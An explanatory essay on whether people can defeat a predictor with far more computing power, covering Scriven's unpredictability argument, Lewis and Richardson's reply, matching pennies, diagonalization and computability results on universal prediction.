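# Whether people can defeat a predictor that has far more computing power than they do

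## What the argument is about

A predictor is whoever or whatever forecasts a person's choice before the person makes it, and an avoider is someone who tries to make that forecast false. In a simple example, the predictor writes "left" or "right" on a card, and the avoider then walks through one of two doors and wins if the card is wrong. An avoider who has read the card can always win by taking the other door, however clever the predictor is.

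The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, used a game of the same kind to argue that even a perfect predictor could not make the avoider unable to disobey. A predictor with no special knowledge announces which way Scriven will turn his head, and he turns it the other way. Each guess between the two options has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess has matched is 1 in 1,024, yet Scriven has been able to turn the other way every time. He conceded that doing the opposite of what one hears is "a fairly trivial feat", but the argument requires only this ability, which a simple computer program also has.

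The standard reply to the worry that no predictor of human choices could be reliable is that the predictor should hide its forecast. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) describes a predictor called Alice who seals her forecast in an envelope, which Bob may open only after he has acted. To defy the forecast, Bob has to work it out himself, and he presumably can't if Alice has far more computing power than he has. The dispute is about whether that is true and whether Bob has other ways to defeat her.

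### Reversing the diagonal

The avoider's trick is to take the predictor's output and do the opposite, which mathematicians call diagonalization. To see where the name comes from, suppose four predictors each fill in one row of a table in advance, forecasting what the avoider will do in each of four cases.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | **left** | right | right | left |
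| Predictor B | left | **left** | right | right |
| Predictor C | right | right | **right** | left |
| Predictor D | left | right | left | **right** |
| What the avoider does | right | right | left | left |

The avoider reads down the bold diagonal and does the opposite of each entry. The bottom row therefore differs from A's row in case 1, from B's in case 2, and so on. Adding more predictors doesn't help, because each new row comes with a new column in which the avoider can contradict it.

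The diagonal rules out only a predictor that never errs, so a reliable one is still possible. Predictor C still gets three cases out of four right, and in a table with a million rows a predictor might be wrong exactly once. To beat C every time, the avoider has to read C's whole row and reverse all of it, which amounts to playing the two-door game over and over with the card face up. The argument also takes the contents of the cells as given, but for a person standing in front of the doors, the whole difficulty may be finding out what even one cell contains.

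In the paper that introduced his computing machines, Turing (1936) used the diagonal argument to show that no general procedure can tell, for every machine, whether it will go on producing digits forever. The usual proof about the halting problem (will a given program ever stop?) takes the same step. If some program could always tell, a programmer could write a second one that uses the first to find out whether a program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it didn't, which is impossible. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that this version is not in Turing's paper, where the word "halt" never appears.

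Turing called the proof that reverses the diagonal the "simplest and most direct proof", but he set it aside because it might leave a reader feeling that "there must be something wrong". The proof he preferred leaves the diagonal unreversed. A machine set to copy out the diagonal eventually reaches its own row, where its instructions amount to "write down what you write down here", so it never finishes.

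The halting result does not apply directly to people. It covers every possible program and sets no time limit, whereas the avoider will have gone through one door or the other by noon. The result does not rule out a correct forecast of which door the avoider will choose.

### What there is to learn about a predictor

"The avoider knows about the predictor" can mean three things, and people who argue about prediction slide between them.

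The avoider may know that a prediction exists without knowing what was predicted. Scriven imagines a man who smirks at a friend and tells him he knows whether the friend will marry a certain girl. The friend may be what Scriven calls "contrapredictive", meaning that he badly wants to prove the prediction wrong, but he can't tell whether marrying her would do that.

Or the avoider may know how the predictor works and what data it has, like someone who has kept the results of their own personality test and the textbook psychologists use to interpret it. If the avoider can also do the calculation, they can work out the prediction, and Scriven's main argument relies on this. If the calculation is too long for them, they can read everything published about the forecasting system and still not know which door is on the card.

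To reverse a prediction, a person must know what it is. They can learn this from an announcement, a leak or, less obviously, the predictor's own conduct. In another of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent looks over a driver's terrible record and refuses on the spot to cover him for collisions. The agent hasn't announced a forecast, but the driver now knows that the agent expects another serious accident, and he may take more care and prove the agent wrong. He doesn't need to understand how insurers calculate risk. The agent's forecast is a revealed prediction, meaning one that the avoider learns before choosing, by whatever means.

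### Computing power, information and time

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and that was also vast enough to work out what would follow. Its information and its computing power are separate advantages. Laplace gave it no deadline, but a real predictor has to finish its forecast before the avoider goes through the door.

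Time and computing power are largely interchangeable. A machine that is ten times as fast does in one hour what a slower one does in ten. The two sides should therefore be compared by how much calculation each can finish before the choice, and there is a compute gap when the predictor can finish far more than the avoider. If the avoider has a month instead of a minute, a calculation that was hopeless may become feasible, even though the predictor's machine is still faster by the same factor.

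More computing power can't supply missing information. Suppose the avoider has decided to let a coin toss settle the choice, the coin already lies under a cup, and nothing in the predictor's records bears on how it landed. A thousand times more calculation on those records wouldn't help the predictor. Most cases are less clear, because extra calculation often does extract more from the same records. Scriven noted that two computers with identical data can differ in what they can predict, because one has found a generalization that the other has missed. So "the predictor lacks the information" is sometimes true and sometimes only means that it hasn't calculated enough yet.

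The literature often doesn't distinguish these resources. Scriven combines all three in a single condition, which requires that the avoider know the predictor's data, have the facilities to calculate what follows from it, and be able to finish before having to choose. Aaronson separates them and sets computing power aside. He argues that Alice needs only a bit more of it than Bob to predict him, so the obstacle worth studying is whether she can physically gather enough information about him. That seems right for Alice, but Bob's computing power still matters a lot, because it determines whether he can work out what is in the envelope.

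### Keeping score with pennies

Game theorists have a standard version of the two doors, called matching pennies. Two players each put down a penny, heads or tails, without seeing the other's, and then uncover them together. The predictor wins a penny from the avoider if the coins match and loses one to the avoider if they differ.

If the predictor matches in a fraction p of the rounds, it gains a penny in those rounds and loses one in the rest. Its average payoff per round, which Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, write in the same way, is

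p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

or twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 50% is therefore worth nothing, 75% is worth half a penny a round, and 100% is worth the full penny. The conversion is a useful corrective to headlines about machines that predict people "better than chance". Aaronson compares an imagined power to predict decisions with 99% accuracy to one with 51%, and expects that only the 99% would strike anyone as threatening. In pennies that is 0.98 a round against 0.02. An accuracy of 0%, which is what the predictor gets when the avoider has seen its coin, costs it a penny every round.

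The game has a single Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In this equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal chances every round, so the predictor is right half the time and earns nothing on average. The equilibrium doesn't show whether a person can actually play that way.

The benchmark also depends on the number of options. With five doors, a blind guess succeeds 20% of the time, so 50% accuracy would be impressive, but with two doors it would be no better than chance. An accuracy figure means little without knowing how many options there were and how often people picked each.

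So far the predictor has had to make a point prediction, naming one door. It could instead give a probability for each door, such as 70% left and 30% right. Aaronson bases his definition of predictability on forecasts of this kind. Roughly, a system is predictable if some physically possible technology could gather enough information about it, without destroying it, to calculate well-calibrated probabilities for what it will do. Probabilities are well calibrated when they match frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

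A single walk through the right-hand door does not refute a forecast of "70% left". The avoider needs a run of choices to refute a probability forecast, and Scriven thought this was just as easy as defeating a point prediction. The strategy is to go left 100 − r per cent of the time when the forecast is r per cent. This works against a forecast of 70%, which is badly off because the avoider goes left only 30% of the time. But when the forecast is 50%, the strategy also gives 50%, so the forecast is correct. To make it wrong, the avoider would have to favour one door, which is exactly the kind of habit that a predictor exploits in matching pennies.

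Calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. A forecaster who always answers "50%" about people who go left half the time is perfectly calibrated but earns nothing on average at matching pennies. A forecaster who gives calibrated probabilities of 70% earns an average of 0.4 of a penny a round by always betting on the likelier side. So a claim that somebody is predictable has to address both whether the probabilities match the frequencies and how far the probabilities are from 50%.

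### A predictor that stands guard

The question matters in practice because advanced AI is the most likely candidate for a predictor with far more computing power than the people it forecasts. Aaronson reports that arguments about machines smarter than any human were part of what drew him to the subject. Suppose somebody built a system to guard humanity against human-made catastrophes, such as an engineered plague or a nuclear war. The people it most needed to forecast would know it was forecasting them, and some would try to surprise it. Scriven analyzed a Cold War example. A defender who masses every interceptor at one city has a 75% chance of handling an attack there. If the attacker can choose between two cities and the defender can only guess which, the chance falls to 37.5%, and with three more cities to choose from it falls to 15%. More computing power might let the defender do better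 than guess. But a guard would also have trouble keeping its forecasts secret, because moving the interceptors or closing a laboratory reveals the forecast, as the insurance agent's refusal did. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests one way to avoid such feedback, which is to have an AI model predict a world in which nobody ever sees its predictions. That could show a guard what people would do if left alone, but not what they will do after seeing it act.

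An avoider might try to escape prediction by calculation, a leak, a coin toss or a hidden fact. The test for each method is whether the predictor would become more accurate if it had a thousand or a million times the computing power but the same information and deadline.

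## Copying the prediction and doing the opposite

Bob can't open Alice's envelope before he acts, but if he has her data and can do her calculations, he can work out the same forecast and then go through the other door. Scriven thought this was much worse for prediction than a forecast that leaks. Hiding the forecast doesn't help against a subject who can calculate it himself. Scriven wrote that "secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," and concluded that in such a case the psychologist has no correct forecast to hide.

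### Scriven's proof

The proof concerns a predictor who tries to infer a choice from some body of information, which includes general laws as well as facts about the avoider. Scriven sets three conditions:

1. The avoider chooses rationally among two or more options, has to take one of them, and could take any of them if he decided to.
2. He wants to falsify the prediction more than he wants any particular option.
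3. He knows what information the predictor has, and he can calculate everything it implies about his choice before he has to choose.

Scriven writes the wish to falsify the prediction as an inequality. Let ūᵢ be what option i is worth to the avoider if the predictor has predicted it, and let u be the extra value he gets from taking an option that the predictor did not predict. The avoider is contrapredictive if

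u > max ūᵢ − min ūᵢ

so the bonus for surprise must be larger than the difference between his best option and his worst. Suppose there is $10 behind the left-hand door and $4 behind the right-hand one. If surprising the predictor is worth $7 to Bob, then going right against a forecast of "left" gives him $11, which beats the $10 he would get by going left as predicted. If surprise is worth only $5, going right gives him $9. He takes the $10, and the forecast of "left" comes true even though he knew about it. Scriven grants that plenty of behaviour is like this. A compulsive person, or a rationally benevolent one, may do what others expect while knowing that they expect it, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

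Suppose the information implies that Bob will go left, and suppose that he really will. Alice is rational, so she concludes that he will go left. Bob has the same information and finishes the same calculation in time, so he knows what she expects. He wants to surprise her, so he goes right, which contradicts the supposition that he goes left. The same reasoning works if the information implies that he will go right. Scriven concludes that the information either implies a false forecast, in which case some of it was false, or implies no forecast at all.

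The argument doesn't depend on chance or on gaps in psychological knowledge. Scriven accepted that, quantum effects aside, the avoider's choice has a cause, and that a psychologist could discover it afterwards. He denied only that anyone could infer the choice beforehand. He compared the result to Gödel's theorem about systems of arithmetic, in which strengthening the system makes more formulas provable but always leaves some that aren't. He thought each advance in psychology would similarly make new predictions possible and leave others out of reach, so psychologists would never know enough to predict everything other psychologists do.

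Copying the forecast and avoiding it helps Bob most when there are few options. If he picks at random among n doors, a predictor who has to guess is right one time in n. Bob's strategy removes that chance, so his expected gain over picking at random is u/n, where u is the value of surprise. This is u/2 with two doors and u/100 with a hundred.

### Reversing the forecast, and bringing in a third person

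Many people reply that the predictor should work out its forecast and then reverse it, since the avoider always does the opposite. Scriven answered that "he won't take that one" is a poor forecast when there are many options. That's true with a hundred doors, but with two doors it identifies his choice exactly. Scriven's better answer was that the predictor has nothing to reverse, because once its information includes the fact that the avoider is contrapredictive, that information no longer implies any particular choice.

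*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966), which criticizes Scriven's conclusion, gives the clearest answer. Alice may reverse her forecast, reverse it again, and then reflect on the whole series of reversals. Her prediction is whatever she finally writes down, and Bob copies that and does the opposite.

Another reply adds a third person, Carol, who watches Alice and Bob, works out that Alice will write "left" and that Bob will do the opposite, and writes "right". Scriven agrees that Carol can succeed, unless Bob also wants to defeat her and knows what she knows. In that case Alice and Carol have named both doors between them, so Bob has to choose which of them to prove wrong. In general, an avoider can defeat one fewer predictor than he has options. With five doors, for example, four predictors can name at most four, which leaves at least one for him to take.

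Carol's success is evidence against the idea that Bob's choice is unpredictable in itself. She has much the same facts as Alice, and she gets the answer right because Bob isn't copying her calculation. So the argument works only if Bob can copy every predictor who might forecast his choice, including one with far more computing power than he has.

### The premise that both can finish

Lewis and Richardson noticed that Scriven sets conditions for the avoider, Bob, but none for the predictor, Alice. If Alice fails because she lacks data or time, we learn only that she was badly equipped. To show that nobody could predict Bob, Scriven has to give Alice perfect knowledge of the facts and laws, perfectly reliable calculation, and enough calculation to finish. Bob needs the same three things to copy her. Lewis and Richardson allow that both might have perfect knowledge and calculate without error.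 They doubt that both can have enough calculation, because the amount each needs depends on how much the other does.

As a toy example, suppose Alice can predict Bob only by following every step of his reasoning and then taking one more step to write down the answer, and Bob can copy Alice only by doing the same with her reasoning. If Bob can do 1,000 steps, Alice needs 1,001. But then Bob needs 1,002 to copy her, and she needs 1,003 to predict him. Whoever can do more steps finishes and the other doesn't. If they can do equally many, neither finishes.

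Lewis and Richardson illustrate the general point with two diagrams. The horizontal axis shows the avoider's amount of calculation and the vertical axis shows the predictor's, so each point represents a contest between the two. The predictor finishes in one region, and the avoider finishes in another. In the first diagram these regions overlap at the upper right, where both sides do enough calculation to finish. In the second diagram the regions don't overlap, so at least one side fails to finish in every contest. The toy example belongs to the second diagram, with the predictor finishing above the diagonal and the avoider finishing below it. Lewis and Richardson compare the question to Lewis Fry Richardson's analysis of arms races. A point in the overlap would be like a pair of armament levels at which each of two rival countries felt that it had enough.

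Scriven's argument depends on an unstated assumption that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations in the same case. "Scriven on Human Unpredictability" calls this the Compatibility Premise. If the predictor finishes and the avoider doesn't, the avoider never learns the forecast and the predictor succeeds. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess, and its failure shows only that it needed more computing power.

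Lewis and Richardson say they can find no reason to accept the premise that Alice and Bob can both finish their calculations, and that the conclusion it leads to is itself a convincing reason to reject it. Scriven's own proof provides most of a stronger argument against the premise. If the regions where each can finish overlapped, then at any point in the overlap Alice would have perfect information and a flawless, completed calculation, so her forecast would be right. But Bob would have finished copying it and would do the opposite, so her forecast would be wrong. Both can't be true, so the regions don't overlap. Shortcuts might let Alice forecast Bob without following his every step, which would move the edges of the regions but couldn't make them overlap. Scriven derived a genuine contradiction and took it to refute the idea that Bob is predictable, but it actually refutes the premise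 that both can finish.

Scriven could answer that Alice does finish, and finds that her information implies nothing. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, show why this can't be right in a deterministic world, where the initial state of the universe, U₀, determines everything that happens later. It determines both the prediction P that Alice writes down and the action A that Bob takes:

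P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀)

An observer outside the universe who wants to forecast Bob's action A needs a prediction P* that equals A. Such a prediction always exists, because U₀ doesn't determine P*. Alice is inside the universe, so U₀ determines both her prediction P and Bob's action A. Requiring P = A as well gives three equations in two unknowns, which may have no solution. If Bob reverses whatever she writes, then A = not-P, and she needs P = not-P, which has no solution. Complete information about U₀ still implies what Bob will do, but Alice can't write down the correct prediction as long as Bob's action depends in this way on what she writes. Scriven failed to distinguish what the information implies from what a particular predictor can produce.

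The Compatibility Premise is easy to accept by accident because "both can in principle finish" has two readings. The harmless reading is that for any given avoider there could be a predictor with enough calculation to finish, and for any given predictor there could be an avoider with enough. The premise makes the stronger claim that the two could both finish against each other. This doesn't follow from the harmless reading, just as it doesn't follow from every whole number having a larger one above it that some number is larger than all of them. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor would lose to some possible avoider. Scriven wanted a single avoider who would defeat every possible predictor, which requires the premise.

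The order matters a lot for predictions about people because the avoider is a particular person, with a particular brain and a set number of hours before the choice. Bob can't copy the forecast, and it doesn't help him that some other possible avoider with a much larger computer could have.

### An avoider with no deadline

Scriven might instead give Bob as much time as he wants. Bob waits to choose until he has either copied Alice's forecast or established that she will never reach one. He is then unpredictable whether or not the Compatibility Premise is true, because he can always do more calculation than Alice, as long as the amount she can do is finite.

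Lewis and Richardson reply that if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor. Suppose both are, so that neither stops before finishing. If one finished, the other would have a fixed calculation to deal with and would eventually finish too. Both would then have finished against each other, as the Compatibility Premise asserts. If the premise is false, neither ever stops, so an unlimited avoider must be able to calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson are willing to suppose an avoider with any limit, however high, but not one with no limit.

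They also point out that Scriven's own conditions rule out this avoider. Bob has to finish calculating before he must choose, so only his speed could be unlimited.

### Facing a much larger computer

For a person with a fixed brain and a fixed deadline, each increase in the predictor's computing power moves the contest straight up Lewis and Richardson's diagram, eventually into the region where the predictor finishes and the avoider doesn't. Suppose Alice's machine is a million times as fast as Bob's and takes an hour to produce her forecast. If Bob has to repeat the whole calculation, he needs a million hours, or about 114 years, so copying the prediction fails.

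Alice may still predict Bob incorrectly. Lewis and Richardson's predictor knows all the relevant facts and laws, but a real one doesn't. It may be wrong because its data are poor, or because Bob tosses a coin to decide. But Bob's plan to copy the forecast and do the opposite doesn't make him harder to predict if he can't carry it out.

Scriven's conclusion partly holds when the predictor and the avoider have equal computing power. In the toy example, neither finishes if both can do the same number of steps, and Alice has to guess. Two psychologists with the same training, the same files and similar computers might be in roughly that position. Scriven was writing about people like them when he discussed psychologists predicting each other, and his pessimism seems reasonable in their case, even though his proof doesn't establish it.

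Bob might settle for a rough copy. He builds a small model that usually agrees with Alice's, runs it in the time he has, gets "left", and goes right. But if Alice knows which model he is using, she can run it too, with very little computation. She sees that it gives "left" and writes "right" on the card. Scriven describes a similar case as the exception to his theorem. In that case, the avoider wrongly believes that he knows all the relevant data the predictor has about him. The data he does know about imply a definite forecast, and the predictor can use its full data to foresee how he will respond. Scriven had missing data in mind, but missing calculation has the same effect. A rough copy can leave Bob worse off than a coin toss, because Alice can calculate how he will try to defy her.

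Bob can also lose by overestimating how much Alice knows. Suppose she has little information, and it happens to lead her to predict that he will choose the right-hand door. Bob assumes that she knows much more, works out that a well-informed predictor would say "left", and goes right, as she predicted. Scriven noted this risk as well. An avoider therefore can't make himself safe just by assuming that the predictor is very well informed.

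Scriven considered the objection that psychologists often know more about a subject than the subject knows about himself. He replied that the avoider can hire his own observers and get the forecast from them, since "what one observer can learn, another may". This solves the shortage of data, but the observers still have to do Alice's calculation before noon. If their computers are no better than Bob's, they can't finish in time, even with complete data about him. If their computers are as good as Alice's, there is no longer a compute gap, though Bob may not be able to borrow that much power.

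Scriven also made a concession that fits the compute gap fairly well. An experienced clinician may give accurate prognoses without being able to say how, and an avoider can't copy a method that nobody can state. A predictor with an unexplained skill, or with data the avoider doesn't know about, can therefore succeed, but "only so long as the mystery is continued". Scriven expected such mysteries to end. The avoider might find a second clinician with the same gift and ask her instead. Or the predictor might prove reliable over a trial period, and an avoider who knew both its track record and its latest prediction could then do the opposite. Scriven drew the odd conclusion that a prediction device might work perfectly throughout its trial and then have to fail, because everyone now had grounds to trust it.

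That conclusion holds only if the avoider learns the latest prediction. Bob may know that Alice has been right in 95 of her last 100 forecasts and still have no idea what she has written today. Scriven partly concedes this when he says that, even if a predictor's guesses prove reliable, knowing about them does not by itself let the avoider escape. If the compute gap is large, Alice could even publish her program, her data and her full record of successes, and Bob would still need 114 years to work out what was on the card.

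For the same reason, some of Scriven's advice to predictors doesn't apply when the predictor's advantage is computing power. He recommended that a predictor with secret data about someone wait to use it until the gain was very large, since acting on it would alert the avoider and spoil later forecasts. Secret data lose much of their value once the avoider learns what they are, but extra computing power doesn't, because learning that Alice has it doesn't help Bob do the calculation.

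### Free will and the speed of computation

British philosophers and scientists returned to the subject around 1970, mostly because of what it might show about free will. The brain scientist Donald MacKay had argued that even if the brain is a deterministic machine, a person's choice stays "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it. As Rummens and Cuypers explain it, MacKay counted a forecast of someone's action as true only if it would stay true whether or not that person learned of it and believed it. No forecast of a human choice meets this condition, so he held that none is true in advance.

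In *Free Will in a Mechanistic Universe?*, Landsberg and Evans (1970) imagined a scientist who tries to predict the future state of a subject's brain and tells the subject the prediction before the time it refers to. They considered the possible outcomes under several definitions of free will and concluded that only an unreasonably weak definition would let us say that everyone in a mechanistic universe has free will. Rummens and Cuypers think this paper and a follow-up by Evans and Landsberg (1972) defeated MacKay's position, because his notion of truth assumed what he needed to prove.

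Even if MacKay had been right, his argument would not help Bob in the two-door game. It concerns whether Bob would be correct to believe a forecast he had been shown, but Alice's forecast stays in its envelope. She is paid if the word on the card matches the door he takes, which can happen even if he would have been entitled to disbelieve the forecast.

The mathematician I. J. Good's three-page note of 1971, "Free Will and Speed of Computation", is closer to the question about computing power. Rummens and Cuypers group Good with Lewis and Richardson as people who thought the outcome depended on how fast each side can calculate, and they reject the idea. They take these writers to be imagining a race in which the predictor makes a secret second forecast, the avoider reacts to that one too, the predictor makes a third, and whoever calculates faster is ahead when the time comes to act. This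 reading isn't quite fair to Lewis and Richardson, who have the avoider copy only the final forecast, but Rummens and Cuypers' objections are still worth considering.

Rummens and Cuypers say that if both sides calculate at finite speeds, the result depends on the details, but for any predictor we can imagine a faster avoider who defeats it, as Lewis and Richardson had already conceded. If both are infinitely fast, the forecast flips between "left" and "right" forever, so the predictor has to give some default answer, and the avoider does the opposite. The predictor always wins only when it is infinitely fast and the avoider is not. Rummens and Cuypers find that case arbitrary. They add that against a very quick avoider, the predictor might be winning only by waiting until an instant before the action, when the avoider has no time to react, and they reasonably doubt that this counts as prediction.

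Their remedy is to make the predictor commit to its prediction at a fixed time, well before the choice. The avoider then has time to respond, and in their view prediction becomes impossible again, however powerful the predictor is.

The requirement is sensible, but copying still fails when it is met. A predictor with far more computing power than a person is not an arbitrary case, because a very advanced machine would have that advantage over a human being. The predictor also doesn't need infinite speed or a last-moment forecast. If Alice seals her envelope at nine in the morning, Bob has three hours to do 114 years of work. Rummens and Cuypers get a different result because in their version of the game the avoider receives the predictor's slip of paper. They say it makes no real difference whether he reads the prediction or calculates it, which is true if he can calculate anything the predictor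 can. It makes an enormous difference for Bob, because he can read a card but can't do the calculation.

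## How much computing power it takes to outguess a predictor

Lewis and Richardson argued that a predictor and an avoider can't both finish their calculations against each other, but they left open how much calculation each one needs. Mathematicians have worked out much of the answer for computer programs. Treating Bob as a program leaves out his coins and private memories. It also gives him the best possible chance of calculating the forecast and reversing it, because a program carries out its steps without slipping or getting tired.

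### Putnam's argument against a universal learner

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted rules that would determine how strongly any body of evidence supports a hypothesis. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no such system of rules could learn everything a good scientist can. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains that Putnam pictured the system as a learning machine that receives a long series of yes-or-no facts and gives a probability for the next one. If the facts follow a pattern that some computer program could generate, the machine should eventually give the correct next fact a probability above 50% and keep doing so. The machine should also be a program, since otherwise nobody could use it.

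No machine can meet both demands. Suppose the series is the doors Bob takes, one a day. Each morning he runs the machine on the record so far. If it gives "left" a probability above 50%, he goes right, and otherwise he goes left. A program could follow this procedure, so his choices form a computable pattern, yet the machine never gives the correct door a probability above 50%. Even a machine that always answers "50%" fails, because Bob then goes left every day and its probability for "left" stays at 50%.

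Putnam's own example of a pattern was a law that the items at prime-numbered positions in a series are red. Carnap, whom Sterkenburg quotes, answered that "no physicist would seriously consider a law like Putnam's prime number law". He proposed to consider only laws of finite span, in which the next item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. His answer is reasonable for physics but less so for Bob, who can go right on prime-numbered days because nobody would expect it.

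Putnam thought scientists escape the problem because they propose theories. They use the earliest proposed theory that still fits the data, and will settle on the true theory if anybody ever proposes it. Sterkenburg replies that this is a framework and not yet a specific method, because somebody has to supply the theories. If a program supplies them, the whole method is a program, and Bob can run it and do the opposite of what it predicts.

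In 1964, Ray Solomonoff suggested a more ambitious predictor that averages over all computable ways of assigning probabilities. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that this average learns every computable pattern, but that no program can compute it. Leonid Levin later made Solomonoff's ideas rigorous using probabilities that a program can approach from below, though it can't determine how close it has come. The resulting forecasts don't have even this weaker kind of computability. If they did, Bob could go left every day until the approximation put "left" above 50%, which must happen eventually because "always left" is a computable pattern. He could then go right once, go left until the approximation passed 50% again, and repeat. The machine would be wrong every time he broke the pattern, so its forecasts would never settle. The breaks may be rare, but they might be enough for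 an avoider who cares about one day in a hundred.

Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method anyone can run has an inductive bias, meaning built-in assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. Using a richer language doesn't remove the difficulty. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) tried to assign probabilities to every sentence of a language that includes arithmetic. Under a standard set of conditions, no such assignment can be defined in arithmetic. Their most natural weakening of the conditions gives an assignment that can be defined in arithmetic, but no program can compute it.

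### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) showed that the pattern that defeats a machine doesn't have to be exotic, a question Putnam's proof leaves open. Legg's predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next symbol. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Legg gives every predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

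For any predictor p, he builds a sequence by reversing each of its guesses:

x₁ = 1 − p(nothing yet), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on.

The predictor p gets every symbol in the sequence wrong. The program that generates the sequence is p plus a few lines that flip each prediction, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p.

Suppose Alice predicts whichever door Bob has used more often, and says "left" when there is a tie. On the first day she says "left", so Bob goes right. On the second she says "right", so he goes left. The count is now tied, so she says "left" and he goes right. Bob always does the opposite of what she predicts, which makes him alternate between the doors. She is wrong every day, even though the pattern is easy to spot. A slightly better predictor would catch this pattern, but a different sequence would defeat that predictor.

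Making the predictor random doesn't help it much. Bob's program can simulate the predictor repeatedly until it has a good estimate of how likely the predictor is to guess each door, and then take the less likely one. The predictor is then right no more than about half the time.

Legg next considered how much a predictor can learn if the sequences are fairly simple. For any number n, there is a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side, waits until enough of them have produced output, and follows one whose output matches the record so far. The difficulty is knowing how long to wait, because some programs stall forever. Legg's solution is to build in one number, h, which is how many of these programs go on producing symbols indefinitely. Once h programs have each produced enough symbols, the predictor stops waiting. Writing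 h down takes about n bits, so the predictor's complexity is roughly

n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1)

plus a constant. For n = 100 that is about 114 bits plus the constant. The predictor exists, but building it requires h, and the halting problem prevents any general procedure for finding h.

A predictor p that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. Some sequence that is at most slightly more complex than p defeats p completely. Since p never learns that sequence, the sequence's complexity must be greater than n, so p's complexity can't be much less than n. A short program therefore can't learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, though it can learn some very complicated ones. For example, if a person makes a million arbitrary choices and then goes left forever, a program that always predicts "left" is right about every choice after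 the first million.

### Counting steps as well as length

These results are about the length of a program, but its running time is what matters to Bob at ten to noon. Legg claims that the results also hold for measures of complexity that include running time, because reversing a single bit adds almost nothing on any reasonable measure. The avoider that defeats a predictor therefore needs about as much computation per round as the predictor does. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Legg treats this extension as trivial and doesn't write out a full proof, but the step he relies on is simple.

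In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns worked out precisely how much computing time diagonalization takes, in a result called the time hierarchy theorem. Suppose every program is stopped after T steps, and any program that hasn't answered by then is counted as answering "no". (In the full theorem, T grows with the size of the problem.) The answers form a table with a row for each program and a column for each case. A new program can be written that gives the opposite of each answer on the table's diagonal, so it differs from every row in at least one place. If this program always finished within T steps, its answers would be one of the rows, and that row would have to differ from itself. The program must therefore take more than T steps on at least one case.

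A program can outguess a predictor that runs for T steps without running for much longer itself, because it can simulate the predictor and reverse its answer. The original proof did this in roughly T² steps, and a better simulation soon reduced this to about T times the logarithm of T. If T is 10¹⁵, the original method takes 10³⁰ steps and the better one takes about 5 × 10¹⁶, or 50 times T, ignoring constant factors. This fits Aaronson's view that Alice needs only a bit more computing power than Bob.

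Suppose Bob can do T steps before noon. Any plan he can carry out in that time, even an attempt to copy Alice and reverse her answer, is one of the programs in the table. If Alice knows his program and its inputs, and has enough computing power to simulate it, she can run it and give its output as her prediction, which will be right for every input. To use a program outside the table, Bob would need more steps than the table allows. Diagonalization therefore works for whichever side has more computing power.

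No paradox arises if a powerful machine can predict what every weaker one will do. Ord and Kieu (2003), in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, point out that the diagonal argument produces a contradiction only when a type of machine can compute its own diagonal. A more powerful type can compute the diagonal of a weaker type without contradiction.

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) applies the theorem to people's decisions. He considers "deciders" who must answer yes or no within a time limit, with silence counting as no. He proves that any general method for predicting their decisions must sometimes take longer than the deciders do. He concludes that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance has to put in at least as much effort as the person making it.

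That conclusion is too strong. The proof covers methods that work for every possible decider, and it shows only that they are slow in some cases. Lloyd's own paper contains a counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order without simulating his brain, because she remembered his previous lunches.

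So Alice may need far fewer steps than Bob uses. The theorem guarantees that she can succeed with somewhat more steps than he uses if she has his program, but usually she has only a record of what he has done.

### The price of trying every program

If Alice has to learn Bob's program from his behaviour, Legg's results guarantee only that she will eventually stop making mistakes. They don't guarantee when, and she may never know that she has stopped. A person who makes a million arbitrary choices before settling on the left-hand door counts as learnable, but a predictor that knew they would settle there would be no use during the first million choices.

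The sequences Legg studies also come from a closed program, which takes no input after it starts. But Bob reads the news, gets phone calls and runs into friends. Even a perfect copy of his program wouldn't give his next choice without those inputs.

Some of the theoretical obstacles to prediction disappear when the avoider has limited computing time. Legg shows that the sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely slow to compute. One short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which, from some point on, a program can produce the first n symbols in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. As a closed program, Bob meets this condition. If he makes one choice a day and thinks for 10²⁰ steps a day, he is under the limit from the 73rd day on.

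But this predictor is far too slow to be practical. After watching 100 choices, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, that would take 2 × 10³⁵ years. It also doesn't run any program a million bits long until it has watched a million choices, which would take more than 2,700 years at one choice a day.

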